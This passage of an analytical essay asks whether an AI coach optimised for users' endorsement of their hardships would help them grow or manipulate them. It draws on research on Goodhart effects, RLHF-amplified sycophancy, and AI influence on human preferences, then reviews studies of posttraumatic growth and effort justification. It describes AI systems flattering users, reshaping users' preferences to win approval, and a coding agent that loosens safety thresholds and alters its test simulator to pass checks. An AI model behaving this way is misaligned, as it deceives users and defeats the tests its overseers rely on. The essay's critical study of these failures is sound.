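The result is benign if growth and error both follow bell curves and growth varies more. If the two are independent and growth has twice the variance of the error, raising a high threshold by one point raises expected growth by about two thirds of a point. The danger comes from heavy-tailed errors, where very large errors are not especially rare. *Take Goodhart Seriously* explains that strong optimisation then increasingly selects cases where the error is large and the goal is tiny by comparison. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of the strong case, large errors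 also tend to occur where the goal is small. If the tail has a shape parameter of 3, for example, doubling an already high threshold cuts the expected value of the goal to a quarter.

The coach could plausibly produce this pattern. A year of running can improve someone's patience only so much, but there is hardly any limit to how grand a story the coach can tell her about it. The coach also has most reason to influence the runners who grew least, because most of the others would have said yes anyway, so the largest errors would go with the least growth. But nobody appears to have measured these tails for endorsement of hardship. The link between large errors and low growth is also not always harmful, because if growth and error both follow bell curves, it increases the growth to expect at a given level of endorsement.

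*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives a condition that a developer could check more easily. In the paper's idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each response by e^(βr), where r is the response's reward and β is the strength of optimisation, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. A behaviour becomes more common exactly when the average of e^(βr) is higher for responses that show it than for those that don't.

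Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 per cent of the coach's messages about injuries are flattering stories and the rest are honest advice. If every flattering story earns one point more than honest advice, training at β = 1 raises the share of flattering stories to 40 per cent, and training at β = 3 raises it to 83 per cent. If honest advice earns one point more, the share falls to 8 per cent at β = 1 and 1 per cent at β = 3. Stronger optimisation therefore makes the coach more or less honest depending on which kind of message earns more.

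Shapira and colleagues measured this difference on factual questions in which the user expresses a mistaken view. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They then had a model generate several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the selected answer more likely to agree with the mistake on questions where agreement had scored higher, and less likely to do so on the others.

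So on most prompts the pressure favoured the truth. That is encouraging, but a rater can look up the answers to factual questions, and the runner cannot look up whether her fracture made her patient. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but have not tested, that the bias towards agreement is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also grades the responses. If they are right, the bias would be worse for the runner, who lives through the year, discusses it with the coach and then grades it.

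### When the coach changes the judge

In the models so far, what counts as a good year stays the same while the measure of it goes wrong. Carroll and colleagues, who devised the example of Alice and the junk food, let the person's standards change as well.

The Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of an AI that makes a series of decisions. At each step, the AI observes the state of the world and chooses an action, which affects the next state and earns a reward. The AI tries to maximise its total reward, and the rule that assigns rewards never changes. A Dynamic Reward MDP adds the person's "cognitive state", written θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how she evaluates things. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ. The AI's action now influences the person's next cognitive state as well as the next state of the world, so it affects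 which reward function she will have later. The same week of training can therefore have one value under the runner's reward function in April and another under her reward function in December.

One of Carroll and colleagues' examples is very close to the coach. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to work out or leave her alone. When she is tired, she values a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. A nudge makes her energised, and she then values nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she is tired. The totals over three occasions depend on which Diana judges them:

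| Who judges all three occasions | Trainer never nudges | Trainer always nudges |
|---|---|---|
| Diana as she was at the start | 30 | −300 |
| Diana as she is on each occasion | 30 | 100 |
| Diana as she is at the end | 30 | 300 |

The runner's case has the same structure. One week in April, her shin hurts and the coach urges her to keep going. She never agreed in January to train on an injury, so her January self would probably tell the coach to stop. In April she herself asks to stop. By December she may approve of the push and want the same again. A coach trained on her December endorsement follows what Carroll and colleagues call the final-reward objective, which counts only her last judgment. They say this gives the AI carte blanche to influence people. In Diana's case, the trainer would gain by nudging her even if there were only one occasion to do so, because the nudge itself leads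 her to approve of it.

Carroll and colleagues then give a different example with exactly the same numbers. Bob does not want an AI to show him conspiracy theories, but if it does, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more of them. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the other system to leave Bob alone. No formula that uses only the numbers can recommend both, because the two cases are mathematically identical. Even a full year of the runner's weekly evaluations might not show the designer whether the coach had helped her mature or indoctrinated her. The designer would need other information, such as whether her shin had healed. Kanwal and Tran similarly conclude that alignment that aims only to satisfy the preferences people express cannot distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that succeeds by shaping what they want.

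### Eight choices of judge

If the final self is a bad judge, a designer could try a different judge. Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, most of which differ in whose evaluation counts. Each notion has a flaw. The table shows how they apply to the runner.

| Notion of alignment | Whose evaluation counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The runner at each moment, for that moment | A few miserable weeks are a good investment if they turn her into someone who scores every later week highly |
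| Final reward | The runner in December, for the whole year | The coach may change her in any way that ends in approval |
| Initial reward | The runner in January, for the whole year | The coach holds her to her January wishes, even if she has good reasons to drop them |
| Natural shifts reward | The runner as she would have become without the coach | The coach has no reason to help her develop better values than she would have reached alone, and it may still influence her in bad ways |
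| Constrained real-time reward | The runner at each moment, provided that the coach leaves the course of her values unchanged | Almost any real coaching breaks the condition, so the coach may do little or nothing |
| Myopic reward | The runner now, for the next step only | Influence that pays off at once, such as flattery, still works, and the coach cannot plan |
| Privileged reward | One version of the runner whom someone has declared correct | Someone has to choose that version, and serving her can still turn the runner into somebody else |
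| ParetoUD | Every version of the runner that could arise, each of whom must find the coach at least as good as no coach | One dissenting version can block any action, which may leave only inaction |

If Diana starts out tired, a system optimising any of five of the eight objectives leaves her on the couch. Under the real-time and final objectives, the system nudges her off it. Under the privileged objective, it does what is preferred by whichever version of Diana has been chosen as the standard. A designer who thinks a trainer should get people off the couch will find the five too cautious, but under the two that nudge Diana, the system would also turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

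Judging by the January self would not protect every runner. Carroll and colleagues test this standard with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would be unhappy as one. An AI that serves his original ambition encourages him to take up poetry and keeps him at it, even though he values each step of his new life at −10. A coach loyal to the January self would do much the same to a runner who had dreamed of marathons and found out by June that she hated running.

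Changing how far ahead the AI plans doesn't solve the problem either. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem for a simple class of cases in which a person can switch once, irreversibly, to a second way of evaluating things. An AI that maximises real-time reward and plans far enough ahead will cause the switch if her long-run average reward is higher after it than it could be without it. A coach that plans over a year has more time to make up the reward it loses while changing someone than a chatbot that plans one reply. But an AI with a short horizon ignores delayed harm. Clickbait pleases readers immediately and destroys their trust later, so only an AI with a longer horizon has a reason to avoid it. Asking the runner again the next summer, as some proposals for feedback given in hindsight would do, might reveal an injury that the December question missed, but it would also give the coach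 another six months to influence her answer.

These examples are tiny, and Carroll and colleagues chose the numbers themselves. The examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't measure how often it would fail with real users. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that AI assistants could help people acceptably without an agreed theory of how to treat someone whose preferences change, since people generally manage to do this for one another. It wouldn't make sense to forbid all influence, because the runner signed up with a coach partly so that it would change her.

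### When the pressure is weak

Three assumptions would make endorsement much less likely to diverge from growth, and each is more realistic for some products than for others.

One is that the coach has little influence over the person who judges it. Carroll and colleagues call a reward uninfluenceable if the person's way of evaluating things would develop identically whatever the AI did. A coach would come fairly close to this if it only sent out a weekly timetable and somebody else asked the runner about her year. It could no longer tell her that the fracture had made her who she is. But it could still schedule pointless dawn sessions, and if effort by itself makes people value a result more, even a timetable would influence how she judges her year.

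Limiting how strongly an AI optimises can also help. Marklund and colleagues study an AI that pursues an imperfect objective which rewards outcomes. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable AI does worse than one that acts with no knowledge of the world or of what its designer wants. The designer could prevent this only by supplying an impractically large amount of information. In their example, an energy company rewards a coding agent for reducing power cuts and passing simulated tests. The agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and then modifies the simulator. They also prove that, however little information the designer can supply, some proxy objective, optimised to some limited degree, will do better than the uninformed AI. They call this Goldilocks' Law.

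For the coach, this means a little training on endorsement could help people even if a lot of it would harm them. But the theorem shows only that a suitable proxy and a suitable strength exist. It does not show that endorsement is such a proxy, or where the safe limit lies. The more alarming result also depends on the assumption that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of others, except perhaps those in the same cluster, which is a strong assumption about human lives.

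Developers usually limit optimisation by stopping training early or by penalising a model for moving far from its original behaviour. Majka and El-Mhamdi cite an earlier proof that such a penalty can fail when rewards are heavy-tailed, because a model can then earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward for a small penalty while doing little good. Product decisions also add pressure, and if they favour endorsement month after month, the total effect could be large even if each round of training is limited.

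The remaining assumption is that helping people grow is the easiest way to increase endorsement. In the terms used by Shapira and colleagues, helpful messages would then receive higher rewards than flattering ones, and stronger optimisation would produce more help. The example of the 100 hardships shows why this may not hold. Suppose that better coaching doubled the number of people who grew to 60, while the endorsement rates stayed at 80 per cent for those who grew and 40 per cent for those who did not. Endorsements would rise from 52 to 64, and 75 per cent of them would be true. Users would benefit greatly, but persuading people to endorse their hardships produced 91.5 endorsements and is probably easier than doubling growth.

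The balance should be better where people can check their own progress. The runner times her ten-kilometre runs, so the coach gains little by falsely telling her that she has become faster. She has no such measure of patience, and if the coach falsely tells her that the fracture made her more patient, she can't easily find out.

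## Studies that compare reported growth with measured growth

The runner can't easily check whether the fracture made her patient, but she can have an opinion about it. Since the 1990s, psychologists have asked people who have been through an accident, an illness or a disaster how much it changed them for the better. The growth these people describe is called reported growth. In some studies, psychologists had also assessed the same people earlier, so they can compare reported growth with measured growth, which is the change between the earlier assessment and a later one. These comparisons give a rough idea of how good a signal the coach's designer would have before optimising for it.

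The idea is rough because the studies asked people whether they had grown, not whether their suffering was worth it. The runner might think she is no more patient than before and still say the medal made the year worth it. But if people judge their growth poorly when asked about it directly, the vaguer question of whether their suffering was worth it is unlikely to measure growth any better.

### The Posttraumatic Growth Inventory

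Most of this research uses the Posttraumatic Growth Inventory, a questionnaire that the psychologists Richard Tedeschi and Lawrence Calhoun published in 1996. Its 21 statements, such as "I developed new interests" and "I have more compassion for others", cover relationships, new possibilities, personal strength, spiritual change and appreciation of life. People rate how much they experienced each change as a result of their crisis, from 0 (no change) to 5 (a very great change), so totals run from 0 to 105. *Does Growth Require Suffering?* (Mangelsdorf, Eid and Luhmann, 2018) cites a review in which 58 to 83 per cent of people reported growth after adversity.

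Critics object that the questions favor reports of growth. Every statement describes an improvement and the lowest answer means no change, so a man whose friends drifted away during his illness can only circle zero. The wording also attributes any change to the illness, so if he has become more compassionate, he has to judge whether that would have happened anyway.

Mangelsdorf and colleagues set out the steps needed for an accurate answer. He must judge how close he is to his friends now, recall how close he was before, compare the two, and work out how much of the difference to credit to the illness. Boals, Griffith and Park (2022) state in the title of a conference talk that *Respondents Do Not Do the Necessary Cognitive Work*, "even when coached".

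### Students assessed before and after a trauma

Frazier, Tennen and colleagues (2009), in *Does self-reported posttraumatic growth reflect genuine positive change?*, assessed undergraduates twice, two months apart, so that they would have ratings from before any trauma occurred. Between the two assessments, 122 students experienced a traumatic event. These students rated their current relationships, sense of meaning and other aspects of their lives both times, and completed the Posttraumatic Growth Inventory the second time. Their Inventory scores were generally unrelated to the changes in their ratings.

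The overall correlation between reported and measured growth was 0.22, on a scale where 1 means a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 means no linear relationship. Boals, Bedford and Callahan (2019) cite that figure in *Perceptions of Change after a Trauma and Perceived Posttraumatic Growth* and report their own attempt to repeat the earlier study over a university semester. Of the 221 students who completed both assessments, 64 had experienced a trauma between them, such as a transport accident, a natural disaster or an assault. Among these 64, the correlation was −0.22. With so few people, that result is compatible with anything from about −0.44 to 0.03, so it isn't good evidence that people who report more growth have grown less, but it does make a strong positive relationship unlikely.

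In both studies, students who reported more growth tended to have become more distressed since the first assessment, while students with more measured growth tended to have become less distressed. Boals and colleagues found a correlation of 0.43 between reported growth and increased distress. This is awkward for the coach's designer, who would hope that warm answers came from the people the hardship had left better off.

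### Asking about then and now

At the end of the semester, Boals and colleagues also asked students to rate how they had been doing at its start, and then how they were doing now, on statements that covered the Inventory's topics without mentioning trauma. Subtracting the first rating from the second measures change without asking students to state it. Among the 64, this difference correlated with measured growth at 0.67. The students apparently knew something about how they had changed that their answers to the Inventory, given in the same sitting, did not show.

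Part of that agreement is arithmetic, because both measures subtract from the same final rating. Let B be a student's rating at the start of the semester, N her rating at the end, and R her later recollection of the start. Measured growth is N − B and the implied change is N − R. (The paper's abstract describes the second subtraction as if the two shared B, but its methods section shows that they share N.) A student who completed the last questionnaire in an unusually good mood would score high on both, even if she remembered nothing about the start of the semester.

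The published standard deviations allow an estimate of how much this matters. The covariance of the two differences is

Var(N) − Cov(N, R) − Cov(N, B) + Cov(B, R),

and the standard deviations fix every term except the last. Suppose that the students' recollections reflected only how they felt at the end of the semester, and were otherwise unconnected with how they had really been. The correlation would then be about 0.3. The shared rating therefore explains a good part of the 0.67 but not all of it.

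Two other results support the same conclusion. Across the full group, students' recollections of the start had a correlation of 0.59 with the ratings they gave at the time. If they had based those recollections only on their present feelings, the correlation would have been about 0.33. Among the 64, the difference between "then" and "now" ratings tracked changes on separate scales for life satisfaction and relationships, with correlations of 0.36 and 0.32, but not changes in gratitude, religious commitment or meaning. Scores on the Inventory did not track changes in any of the five.

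The paired ratings also let people say they had got worse. On average the 64 students rated themselves 2.9 points lower than they remembered being, and their measured scores had fallen by 4.7 points.

It isn't clear why the Inventory did so much worse. Respondents have to judge in one step how much they changed, and they have to credit the change to the trauma. Either could be the problem. The coach's question, "Was it worth it?", has both features. The runner can give a single verdict on the hardship without recalling what she was like in January.

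Even with the better method, students' recollections accounted for only 35 per cent of the variation in their actual state three months earlier, and Boals and colleagues expect accuracy to fall as more time passes.

### Patients and a pandemic

In *Retrospective and prospective measures of post-traumatic growth reflect different processes*, Corman, Rubio and colleagues (2021) followed patients in three French hospitals who received stem cell transplants for blood cancers and related diseases. The patients completed scales for the Inventory's five areas in the week after the transplant and again about five months later. They also completed the Inventory itself the second time, and their average answer was 2.67 out of 5, which suggests moderate growth. But scores on the repeated scales had fallen in four of the five areas. Overall, 5.6 per cent of patients had improved by more than measurement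 error would readily explain, and 40.8 per cent had declined by that much.

The correlation between reported and measured growth was 0.25. If both follow bell curves, 58 per cent of the patients who reported more growth than the median patient also had more measured growth than the median patient, compared with 50 per cent by chance. That gives a likelihood ratio of 58/42, or about 1.4, compared with 2.0 in the invented example of the 100 hardships before any optimisation. Since the patients declined on average, a patient with more measured growth than most may not have grown at all.

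This study has weaknesses of its own. Only 91 of the 187 patients completed the last questionnaire, and 30 had died. The patients also completed the first set of scales too late to show what they were like before they fell ill.

Noise is a more general problem, because each assessment contains some error and subtracting one from another combines the errors of both. If half the variation in measured change were noise, a true correlation of 0.35 would show up as about 0.25. Park, Wilt and colleagues (2023), in *Does perceived post-traumatic growth during the COVID-19 pandemic reflect actual positive changes?*, tried to remove this error with a statistical model. They surveyed Americans online five times during 2020, with between 712 and 860 people in the waves they analysed, and compared reported growth with changes in social support, meaning, peace and faith over three intervals. Even after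 the correction, they found few of the correlations they were looking for, and they concluded that reported growth was largely illusory.

They also found that some people reported growth at every wave, and that this stable tendency was more closely related to real gains than a report on any one occasion was. A runner who usually says that hardship improves her may therefore tend to gain from it. But in that case, the designer learns from her answer what she is generally like, and very little about whether this particular year did her good.

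Park and colleagues mention two earlier studies that used similar models and found more agreement between reported and measured growth. One found weak links between reported growth and gains in purpose and self-efficacy after spinal cord injury. The other found agreement among pupils starting high school, but only in the small group for whom the move was central to their identity. The runner may be in such a group if running is central to hers.

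In *Character Growth Following Collective Life Events*, Gander and Wagner (2021) used character assessments that German-speaking adults had completed on a public website before the pandemic. In the summer of 2020, they asked the same people how they had changed. The 366 participants believed they had gained in 21 of 24 character strengths, most of all in gratitude. Among the 150 who retook the original test, scores had risen for only two strengths, humility and prudence. The typical correlation between believed and measured change in the same strength was 0.07.

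Participants also rated how someone close to them had changed. The strengths they thought had grown most in that person were largely the ones they thought had grown most in themselves (a correlation of 0.81 across the 24 strengths), and neither ranking matched the measured changes. Perhaps people were drawing on a general idea of how a crisis changes character.

### Whether they would have grown anyway

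Growth measured after a hardship may not have been caused by it. Young adults tend to mature anyway, and people recover from bad periods. Mangelsdorf and colleagues count a change as growth only if it takes someone above their original level and beyond ordinary development. In their example, a father who loses his only child withdraws from his friends and later returns to them. He has recovered, but he has grown only if those relationships become better than they were before the loss.

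Mangelsdorf and colleagues combined 122 longitudinal studies with 98,436 participants, leaving out any retrospective measures. Self-esteem, relationships and a sense of mastery tended to rise after major events, both happy and painful. They found no general evidence that painful events had a stronger effect, and no growth in meaning or spirituality. Most of the studies with a control group found no significant difference between people who had gone through the event and people who had not.

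This evidence bears most directly on whether hardship is necessary for growth, because it suggests that people often grow in the same ways through more pleasant experiences, or just by getting older. Hardship may still help some people, since an average can obscure a minority who needed it, and Mangelsdorf and colleagues ask for more controlled studies. But a designer who found that runners became more patient during the programme would still need to know how much patience people of the same age had gained without it.

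### What friends and relatives notice

If a hardship has really changed someone, the people around her might notice. In *Investigating the veracity of self-reported post-traumatic growth*, Blackie, Jayawickreme and colleagues (2015) recruited 99 adults who had been through a potentially traumatic event in the past five years, along with friends, relatives or colleagues who had known them since before it. Everyone completed a version of the Inventory that pairs each improvement with a matching decline, such as a greater feeling of self-reliance with a diminished one.

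Friends and participants agreed about who had changed for the worse, with a correlation of 0.40 between their average scores. For positive change, the correlation was only 0.16, too weak to rule out chance. Friends also reported more negative change than participants did, rating it 1.99 out of 5 on average, compared with the participants' 1.37.

Blackie and colleagues found more agreement when they compared profiles, meaning which of the five areas had changed most and least in each person. If a woman said that her relationships had improved more than her faith, her friends tended to say so too. The average correlation for positive change was 0.36, and it was still 0.31 after they removed the pattern typical of the whole group, so the agreement is harder to dismiss as a shared stereotype. People may therefore be right about which areas they have grown in, even if their overall score is a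 poor guide to how much they have grown.

Earlier studies had found more agreement. Blackie and colleagues cite correlations from 0.51 to 0.72 between traumatised students and their friends or relatives, and from 0.28 to 0.65 between women with breast cancer and their husbands. But a study that asked open questions ten years after a breast cancer diagnosis found that informants confirmed only the negative changes.

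Friends are not fully independent witnesses either. They may want to believe that someone they love is coping, or may repeat what she has told them. When two friends described the same person, their agreement on what was distinctive about her growth was not statistically significant, though only 40 participants had a second informant. If the runner has spent the autumn repeating her coach's claim that the fracture taught her patience, her friends could confirm it in good faith.

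### Genuine and illusory growth

Boals (2023), in *Illusory posttraumatic growth is common, but genuine posttraumatic growth is rare*, distinguishes three things that researchers had often called by the same name. Perceived growth is what a person believes about how she has changed, which is what the Inventory measures. Genuine growth is a real change for the better. Illusory growth is a belief in growth that a person unknowingly makes up because it helps her cope. A score of 70 on the Inventory could reflect genuine growth, illusory growth or a mixture, though Boals thinks reported growth is mostly illusory.

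Evidence about how people cope fits this. Boals and colleagues found that students who tended to cope by avoidance, such as refusing to believe that something has happened, reported more growth (a correlation of 0.37). Frazier and colleagues found that trying to see events in a positive light was correlated with reported growth but not with measured growth.

An illusion might still do people good, in which case a designer could argue that it hardly matters whether the runner's belief is true. Studies that follow people after they report growth give mixed results:

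- Chen, Ortega Bechara and colleagues (2022), in *Perceived posttraumatic growth after interpersonal trauma and subsequent well-being*, followed 636 Colombian students whom someone had seriously hurt. Those who reported more growth did better some months later on 15 of 17 outcomes, including sleep and hope, after adjustment for how they had been doing at the start.
- Yong (2026), in *Longitudinal effects of COVID-19 posttraumatic growth on college adjustment*, followed 2,368 students in Singapore and used a scale from −3 to 3, which lets people report changes for the worse. Reported growth predicted better adjustment to college and fewer depressive symptoms a year later, but only among women. It did not predict anxiety in either sex.
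- *Posttraumatic Growth Reported by Soldiers Deployed to Iraq* found the opposite in a group of 479 soldiers whom researchers had first tested before they left. Those who reported more growth five months after coming home had more post-traumatic stress ten months after that.
- *Does perceived posttraumatic growth predict observed changes* (2024) tested whether believing that one has grown leads to growth later. Participants completed short assessments twice a day in three-week bursts over six months, more than 32,000 assessments in all, and their beliefs did not predict later change.

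Yong takes her results as support for the value of reported growth, and they are some of the best recent evidence for it. But she first surveyed the students in September 2022, so she had no measure of them from before the pandemic. Her results and those of Chen and colleagues suggest that the belief may be useful, or that people who hold it were already on a better path. Neither explanation would show that the hardship produced the growth they reported.

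### What the defenders say

Researchers still debate what explains reported growth. *Guilt, shame, and fear in relation to posttraumatic growth through psychological flexibility* (2026) lists genuine transformation, a new sense of meaning, positive thinking and defensive reframing as possible explanations.

Defenders can draw several replies from Tedeschi and Calhoun's theory. In this theory, growth follows only from "seismic" events, which shake a person's basic beliefs. *Understanding Posttraumatic Growth Following Lifetime Trauma* (2026) describes people first trying to make sense of what happened, then getting intrusive thoughts under control, and finally reflecting deliberately until they have rebuilt their beliefs. A minor accident might never start this process, and two months could be too short to finish it. The theory also allows growth and distress to exist together, so the finding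 that distressed people report more growth doesn't refute their view.

Defenders can add that the deepest changes are inward. *Traumatic events and psychological wellbeing among Palestinians* (2025), following Tedeschi, presents growth as fundamentally re-evaluating one's beliefs about life. Blackie and colleagues acknowledge that friends may not see such a change. Ordinary questionnaires might miss it too, if people's standards shift. After a year of hard training, the runner may be more patient than she was in January but rate her patience lower, because she better understands how much patience running demands. Corman and colleagues raise this problem for every study that compares assessments from before and after, including their own.

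The reply about friends is reasonable, but the one about questionnaires is less convincing because the repeated scales already ask about inner life, including gratitude and a sense of purpose. Shifting standards could distort those scales, though the results from Boals and colleagues are evidence against that as the main explanation. Their students rated "then" and "now" in one sitting, presumably by the same standards. If the Inventory detected growth that the other scales missed because standards had shifted, its scores should have correlated positively with the difference between those two ratings. The correlation was −0.24 and not statistically significant.

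Measured growth is also open to dispute. *The Many Pathways to Personal Growth*, a 2026 editorial, points out that some researchers treat growth as part of well-being, others as an effort to change oneself, and others as something that follows adversity. A low correlation could therefore arise partly because two questionnaires measure different things. Corman and colleagues used a life satisfaction scale to stand for appreciation of life, but it was barely related to the part of the Inventory it was supposed to match.

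### Students and short follow-ups

The two studies that compare students before and after a trauma ran for two or three months. They can show that people are quick to report growth that has not appeared on other measures, but they can't rule out that it will appear later, since Boals and colleagues accept that genuine growth may take months or years. They also can't show whether people become better judges of their growth with time. Someone who looks back after five years has had longer to see what lasted, but has to remember further back to make the comparison. Undergraduates also cover a narrow range of ages and incomes, and at nineteen people may be changing quickly for reasons unrelated to trauma.

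Most of the hardships studied were also unlike a year of marathon training. Christian Jarrett, writing for the British Psychological Society, describes a study by Owenz and Fowers that likewise cast doubt on reported growth after break-ups, which are closer to everyday life than a transplant. But the runner chose her hardship, it had a goal and a finishing time, and some of what she gained is easy to check. That could make her a better judge of her growth than a student after a car crash, or a worse one, because she chose to put in a year of effort and so has more reason to believe that it was worthwhile.

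## Experiments on effort: does hardship raise the value people see in it?

Effort inflation, whether the coach adds hardship or exaggerates it, can raise endorsement only if people value something more because it took effort to get. Psychologists have tested that idea since the 1950s, mostly in short experiments where people make an effort or endure embarrassment to get something minor. Participants usually rate what they got, such as a discussion group or a mug, and nobody asks them whether the hardship was worth it. None of the experiments involved an AI that set the hardship or talked to people about it.

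### Why effort might add value

The best-known explanation is Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, in which people find it unpleasant to hold two conflicting beliefs and change one of them to get relief. A runner has two such beliefs if she thinks that she gave up a year for a marathon and that the marathon was disappointing. Aronson and Mills (1959), in *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group*, describe two ways to reduce the conflict. She can decide that the year wasn't so bad, or that the marathon was better than it seemed. Psychologists call the second "effort justification". Either change works for the coach, because both make her more likely to say yes.

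Other explanations also predict that effort will add value:

- By contrast, almost anything looks good straight after something unpleasant.
- People may infer quality from cost, because things that take more work are often better.
- People may have learned to find effort rewarding. *The pleasure of effort* describes studies in which rats and children worked harder on a task if they had earlier received rewards for a hard task instead of an easy one.

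The explanations differ in what a coach would have to do. A contrast effect probably fades too soon to matter a week after the race. If people infer value from effort, the coach might only need to claim that the work was hard. Dissonance should require the runner to believe that she chose the hardship freely. In January, she did freely choose at least the early mornings.

### The embarrassment test

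Aronson and Mills recruited 63 college women for group discussions about the psychology of sex and randomly assigned 21 to each of three conditions. In the severe condition, women had to pass an "embarrassment test" to join by reading 12 obscene words and two explicit passages from novels aloud to the male experimenter. In the mild condition, they read five words related to sex but not obscene. Women in the third condition joined without a test.

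Every woman then listened through headphones to what she thought was her new group talking. It was a recording, the same for everyone, of three students haltingly discussing the sexual behaviour of animals. Aronson and Mills had made it as dull as they could, so that it would clash with the effort some of the women had made to hear it.

The women rated the discussion and the speakers on 17 scales from 0 to 15. Their totals averaged 195 in the severe condition, 171 in the mild condition and 167 with no test. The gap between severe and mild is about 0.7 standard deviations, which is fairly large for an experiment of this kind. But with so few women, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 45 points.

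The mild test made no appreciable difference, so the coach may achieve nothing by adding a little extra hardship. Dissonance theory predicts that the effect will be strongest where the reward is poorest. If that holds for runners, effort inflation would work best on those who gained least from their year, which is the pattern that made optimisation most harmful in Majka and El-Mhamdi's model.

Later laboratory studies had mixed results. In *The effects of severity of initiation on liking for a group* (1966), Gerard and Mathewson changed the procedure to rule out rival explanations. Dissonance researchers have since cited the experiment as evidence that suffering adds value mainly when people believe it earned them the reward. That belief would not matter if the reward only seemed better by contrast with the suffering. In *What does being initiated severely into a group do?* (2013), Kamau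 repeated the original experiment with 70 people and paid about half of them an extra reward for completing the task. The effect of severity depended on whether people received the extra reward. A 1962 experiment by Schopler and Bateson went against the theory. Among people who had a severe initiation, the most embarrassed liked the group less than the others did.

### Initiations outside the laboratory

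Real initiations last for weeks and hurt more than reading aloud, so they are closer to the runner's year. In *Affiliation During Naturalistic Severe and Mild Initiations* (2001), Lodewijkx and Syroit compared newcomers to two Dutch student organisations. One took about 200 women to a campsite for a week, where they gave up their names, clothes and watches. They slept and ate too little, dug ditches and stood through roll-calls of up to four hours. Back in the city, they attended evening gatherings where senior members might humiliate them. The other organisation's camp was much gentler.

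Newcomers to the severe organisation reported worse experiences and lower moods than newcomers to the mild one, but did not like their group more. Shortly before becoming full members, two random samples of 46 women from the severe organisation rated it 3.96 and 4.16 out of 5 on average, and 46 newcomers to the mild one rated theirs 4.12. Across both organisations, how much newcomers liked their group was not significantly related to how unpleasant they rated the first bad initiation experience they listed. Those whose mood was low at the campsite liked their group less (a correlation of −0.53), and those who had more friendly chats with other newcomers liked it somewhat more.

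The study did not assign students to the organisations at random. One organisation admitted only women, while the other was smaller, mixed and more liberal, and any of these differences could have hidden an effect of severity. But Aronson and Mills had warned that harsh clubs attract people who badly want to join, which should have made members value the severe organisation more even if severity itself had no effect.

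Cimino and Thomas, in *Does hazing actually increase group solidarity?* (2022), followed six sets of recruits through induction into an American fraternity and also found little support for the idea that hazing increases solidarity. The recruits answered surveys at five points over ten weeks, rating how harsh and how much fun the process was, according to The Daily Texan's *Study finds hazing may not strengthen group solidarity in fraternities* (2022). Cimino told the newspaper that harsher treatment went with slightly more solidarity, but that this link was "dwarfed" by the link between fun and solidarity.

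Feeling solidarity with a fraternity is very different from judging a year of training. Still, if enjoyment raises endorsement more than hardship does, an AI coach trained on users' endorsement should learn to make running more fun, which would be one of the better outcomes.

### Effort ahead and effort behind

In other experiments, effort lowers the value people see in a reward, which economists and psychologists call effort discounting. *A Pilot Study of Behavioral, Physiological, and Subjective Responses* asked boys with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder and a comparison group to choose between memory tasks that paid different amounts. The harder the task, the less its reward was worth to them. Difficulty accounted for about three quarters of the variation in value not explained by other factors in the analysis (partial eta squared = 0.75). Effort discounting affects choices about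 future effort, which people can avoid by choosing something easier.

Much of the evidence that effort adds value comes from people looking back on effort they can no longer avoid. One example is the IKEA effect, the tendency to value products more if one assembled them oneself. But effort often does add something, such as a finished shelf or the runner's fitness. A pointless dawn session adds nothing like that, so the IKEA effect is weaker evidence for effort inflation than it first appears.

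Marcowski, Białaszek and Winkielman (2025), in *Effort Can Have Positive, Negative, and Nonmonotonic Impacts on Outcome Value*, compared effort still to be made with effort already made. They offered 91 people repeated choices between a sum of money and a mug worth 15 Polish zloty, about four dollars. Some participants read that they could have the mug if they climbed between 45 and 270 stairs. Others read that the mug was already theirs and that they had earned it by climbing that many. In one version everything was imaginary. In the other, people first climbed 270 steps on a machine, saw the actual mug, and knew that they would receive the result of one of their choices.

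In the real version, more stairs made people less likely to choose the mug if they had yet to make the climb, and more likely to keep it if they had already made it. The second effect was about half the size of the first, and its confidence interval barely excluded zero (0.01 to 0.19). In the imaginary version, more stairs made the mug less attractive whether the climb came before or after the choice.

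People also varied a great deal. Marcowski and colleagues fitted value curves to choices about past effort, both real and imaginary. Of these curves, 16 per cent rose steadily with effort, 25 per cent fell steadily, and the rest changed direction. A coach that made everyone's year harder would therefore lead some people to value the year less, even in hindsight, but one that learned about each user could add hardship only for those who responded well to it.

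Harmon-Jones, Matis and colleagues (2024), in *Does effort increase or decrease reward valuation?*, propose that perceived control determines whether effort raises or lowers the value people place on a reward. They varied how much effort people made and how much control people thought they had over getting a reward, then measured an electrical brain response commonly used as a sign of how much someone values a reward. High effort produced a larger response than low effort when people thought they had a lot of control, and a smaller one when they thought they had little.

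For the runner, this suggests that the dawn runs could gain value in her eyes, because she can see them as necessary for finishing, and that the fracture could lose value, because it just happened to her. The coach's story that the fracture made her would then help the coach by presenting an accident as something she had to go through to finish. In an earlier experiment, *The effect of perceived effort and perceived control on reward valuation*, Harmon-Jones, Willoughby and colleagues had described the key belief as being that the effort was necessary to obtain the reward. If this account is right, persuading people that their suffering was necessary is a way to make them value what came of it.

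However, a brain response within a second of seeing a reward is a poor measure of how someone would judge a year after thinking it over, and other studies using this measure have had conflicting results. Huang, Zhou and colleagues found a larger response to rewards after people had used self-control, whereas *Inefficient integration between effort and reward in anhedonia* found that the response depended less on the size of the reward after people had worked hard.

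### What the large replication tested

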